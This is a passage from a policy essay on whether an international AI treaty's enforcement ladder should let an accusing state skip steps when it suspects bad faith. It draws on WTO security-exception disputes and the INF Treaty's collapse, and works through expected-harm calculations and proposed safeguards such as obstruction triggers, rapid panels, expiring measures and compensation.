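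The United States refused to remove the tariffs. Its trade office, USTR (2022), said that the United States "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and had held this view for over 70 years. Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* called that a self-serving reinterpretation of history, since the United States had helped draft the exception in 1947. The United States then appealed to the WTO's appeals court, which had no judges, so the cases were put on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*.

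In March 2026 the United States proposed, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), that each WTO member decide for itself both whether an emergency exists and whether its action is necessary. A panel could only note that the member had invoked the exception. The United States argues that litigation is futile because no government would withdraw a measure it thought essential to its security. That fairly describes what the United States did in 2022. But if an AI treaty adopted the same rule, a panel could record that Arland had claimed an emergency but could not ask whether the building was a smelter.

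The Biden administration had suggested a more useful version in December 2024. It would let a country hurt by a security measure seek "rebalancing" without anyone judging the security claim, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Under a similar rule for AI, Arland could halt Borland's chips on its own judgment and compensate Borland if the suspicion proved wrong, and no tribunal would have to decide whether Arland had been sincere. That could work for a two-week shutdown, but not for an air strike that killed people.

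### Two accusations and no referee

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in a dispute of this kind. It took effect in 1988 and banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The same month, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), a nuclear security organisation, Russia replied that the American Mk-41 launchers meant for missile defence in Romania broke the treaty. On ships, the same type of launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Russia Matters, Russia also complained about American drones and the boosters used in missile tests.

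The treaty gave neither side a way to prove its case. Scher and colleagues note that its inspections lasted only 13 years, so they had ended in 2001. Its Special Verification Commission could discuss complaints but had no independent members who could rule on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that both governments raised their concerns there in November 2016 without making progress. A three-day meeting of the commission in December 2017 also brought no breakthrough. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the United States said visible differences in its land-based launchers showed they couldn't fire cruise missiles, but Russia was not persuaded.

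An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that each side show the other its disputed equipment. An exhibition would let Russia make its case if its 9M729 missile had a range below 500 kilometres, but if the range was longer, Russia would have to destroy every 9M729 to comply. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher, but on its own terms. The United States and its allies stayed away, saying that nobody could judge a missile's range from a static exhibit.

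By then the United States was already leaving. Its European allies had persuaded it to give Russia 60 days to comply, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Sixteen days after that, it tested a land-based cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher. The Pentagon said the launcher in Romania was a different system, but the test made Russia's complaint seem more plausible.

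Russia probably did break the treaty, and NATO governments agreed with the American finding. But President Trump had also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The United States would therefore have had a reason to leave even if Russia had complied, which made it harder to tell how much the violation influenced the decision. One witness at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing accepted that Russia was cheating but argued that violations were easier to expose and reverse inside the treaty than without it.

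In October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered mutual inspections of the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and the American launchers in Romania and Poland, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. A similar exchange in 2014 might have settled at least the question of the launchers. By 2020 the treaty had already ended, and Russia reportedly had four battalions of the missile.

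### The case for an exception

The strongest argument for a bad-faith exception is that a patient cheat can use every step to gain time. Suppose an AI treaty's ladder has four steps, and at each one the accused state may request ten more days. An honest state asks a quarter of the time, which adds ten days on average. A cheat can ask every time without any single request looking improper, and so gain 40 days, which is longer than the 30-day run in the earlier example.

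However, the pattern of requests can reveal a cheat before the last step. If cheats always ask for more time and innocent states do so a quarter of the time, one request raises the probability of cheating from 28% to 61%, as the refused inspection did in the earlier example. A second request raises it to 86%. Without an exception, Arland would still have to grant the third and fourth requests. These figures assume that an innocent state's requests are independent. An understaffed ministry might be late with everything for the same innocent reason, in which case Arland would learn very little from the second request.

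An exception for obstruction can also change how a cheat behaves. If locking a gate leads straight to the next penalty, Borland gains no time by doing it.

### What if China signs intending to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any AI treaty with China. They argue that Beijing wants one because it "intends to cheat". They expect that American courts would make American companies obey the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They also argue that China is behind in AI, so a slowdown that bound only its rivals would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating in the Cold War. They consider verification nearly impossible, since the same model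 can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

That last point is a good objection to limits on how people use a model, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and they think strict enforcement could keep these chokepoints effective for up to ten years. If the United States can track chips well enough to withhold them, it can probably track many of them for a treaty. They could fairly answer that verification, unlike export controls, requires access to buildings inside China.

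In their own Versailles example, other governments knew about the German violations and did nothing. Those governments lacked the will to act, so a right to skip steps wouldn't have helped.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shares much of their pessimism. McGuire worked on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, and recalls that Washington sent technical experts to the two governments' 2024 talks on AI safety, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. But McGuire thinks incentives can change bad faith, and argues that China would be far more likely to comply if it feared that the United States would detect a violation and retaliate. Both countries would also suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. McGuire would increase the pressure by tightening export controls until the American lead grew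 from 8 months to 18 or 24. China might reasonably read that as a punishment that would continue even if it complied.

Scher and colleagues also start from distrust, so their draft has the two superpowers check on each other directly. This is a better reply than vouching for China's intentions, which nobody outside its leadership can do, but it depends on how well the monitoring works.

Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about China, their argument is a reason not to sign, rather than to sign with an exception for distrust. If a general belief that Beijing will cheat counted as proof of bad faith, Washington could skip every step on the day the treaty took effect. Beijing could do the same, citing the American withdrawal from the Iran deal and the tariffs that Washington kept after losing at the WTO. A government that loses all confidence in the other side can use the withdrawal clause,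 as the United States did with the INF Treaty. Withdrawing is a more honest way to act on distrust, because it gives everyone notice and the departing state gives up its own rights.

### When is it worth skipping a step?

The earlier test of how sure Arland should be also works for skipping a step. With p again as the probability of guilt, W as the harm from waiting if Borland is guilty and A as the harm of acting if it is innocent, Arland should skip the step only if

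p × W > (1 − p) × A

W covers only what could go wrong during the step Arland wants to skip. Suppose a finished model would do 1,000 units of harm and the next step is a 14-day wait for a ruling. If the run has months left, it might have a 2% chance of finishing during the wait, so W is 20. If the run is nearly complete, the chance might be 50%, so W is 500. The table shows how sure Arland has to be, assuming each measure would stop the run at once.

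| Measure | Harm if Borland is innocent (A) | Certainty needed, run has months left | Certainty needed, run nearly complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the chips for two weeks | 10 | 33% | 2% |
| Sanctions | 50 | 71% | 9% |
| Air strike | 2,000 | 99% | 80% |

Say Arland puts the probability at 60%. If the run has months left, Arland may switch off the chips but should wait for the ruling before imposing sanctions, because the expected benefit of imposing them early (0.6 × 20 = 12) is less than the expected harm (0.4 × 50 = 20). If the run is nearly complete, it may switch off the chips and impose sanctions without waiting. It still shouldn't bomb the site, because the expected benefit (0.6 × 500 = 300) is less than the expected harm (0.4 × 2,000 = 800). A real emergency therefore justifies skipping some steps, but not every measure at the top of the ladder.

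The formula assumes Arland counts all the harm. Suppose 45 of the 50 units of harm from wrongful sanctions fall on Borland and 5 on Arland. If Arland considers only its own losses, it compares 12 with 2 and imposes the sanctions months too early. Now suppose the sanctions also win Arland's chip companies new customers worth 10. Arland then has a net gain of 5 even when it knows Borland is innocent.

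This can happen without a government lying. An official who already wants tougher export controls may find the informant a little more convincing. In the banana dispute, the United States targeted more trade than the arbitrators would allow. Russia's transit restrictions served its trade policy as well as the security interests it claimed.

If an accusation of bad faith is enough to skip steps on the ladder, complying with the treaty no longer protects a state from harsher sanctions. The next table uses the earlier example, in which cheating gained Borland 30 and treaty membership was worth 10 a year to an honest state. The chances of punishment are invented.

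| Rule | Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest state | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 60% | 5% | 55 | 200 |
| An accusation is enough | 80% | 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Refused access is enough | 80% | 7% | 41 | 143 |

Under the second rule, Arland catches more cheats, but no penalty can both deter Borland and keep honest states in the treaty. The third rule does better than no exception, as long as honest states rarely refuse inspectors.

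### Repairs

The most valuable fix is a trigger that anyone can check. A treaty could list the acts that count as obstruction, such as failing to admit inspectors within 24 hours, ignoring an interim order or moving chips after a complaint. It should treat lateness as refusal and allow one extension per dispute instead of one per step. Then Borland couldn't exploit visa problems or missing paperwork.

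Arland could abuse this trigger too, by demanding entry to a secret military base and waiting for the refusal. Inspectors could reduce the problem by covering sensitive equipment, or by checking the power and network cables first. A refusal should let Arland move up only one step on the ladder. Borland's refusal might justify holding its chip shipments, but it is weak grounds for a strike.

Someone independent has to confirm that the trigger has occurred. A panel of three people on permanent call could do this within 48 hours, because they would only have to decide whether Borland let the inspectors in, not whether it was training a model. If the panel missed its deadline, reversible measures could continue but anything harsher would have to wait, so neither side could win by keeping the panel from meeting.

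Even a 48-hour delay matters in a short training run. Suppose inspectors reach the smelter on day 23 of the 30-day run and Borland turns them away. If Borland's chips need new licences every week and the other states stop issuing them that day, the last licence could still be valid until day 30, when the model is finished. With three-day licences, the chips would stop by day 26. Arland and its partners would therefore have to withhold the licences first and let the panel confirm or cancel the measure by day 25. Acting before the panel rules is tolerable only because Borland could switch its chips back on if the panel ruled in its favour.

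An emergency measure should also expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless the panel renews it. Otherwise a temporary halt could become a permanent embargo that no one approved. The countdown should pause while Borland keeps inspectors out, and Arland shouldn't be able to restart the measure with the same evidence.

Later review works better if Arland has to commit to its reasons beforehand. The trade-law exception doesn't require states to notify other members of a security measure (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), and the public statement that the MIRI draft requires can come after the attack. An AI treaty could require Arland to give the panel a sealed file of its evidence before acting. The panel wouldn't have to open the file during the crisis, but Arland couldn't invent a better reason afterwards.

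Compensation would directly reduce what an accuser gains from a false accusation. If Arland had to repay the 45 units of harm that wrongful sanctions did to Borland, it could no longer profit from accusing a state it knew to be innocent. At a probability of 60%, though, its companies' extra 10 in sales would still make the accusation worthwhile, since 12 + 10 is more than 20. Making Arland give up those profits as well if the accusation proves false would remove that incentive. Arland should have to pay even for an honest mistake, because a tribunal would otherwise have to prove what its leaders believed.

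These rules would not physically stop a superpower convinced it faced an emergency, and the American position at the WTO suggests how such a state would respond to a ruling against it. But the rules could still influence other governments. If the panel found that Borland had let the inspectors in, the other members would have no duty to join Arland's sanctions, and Borland would have a claim for its losses.
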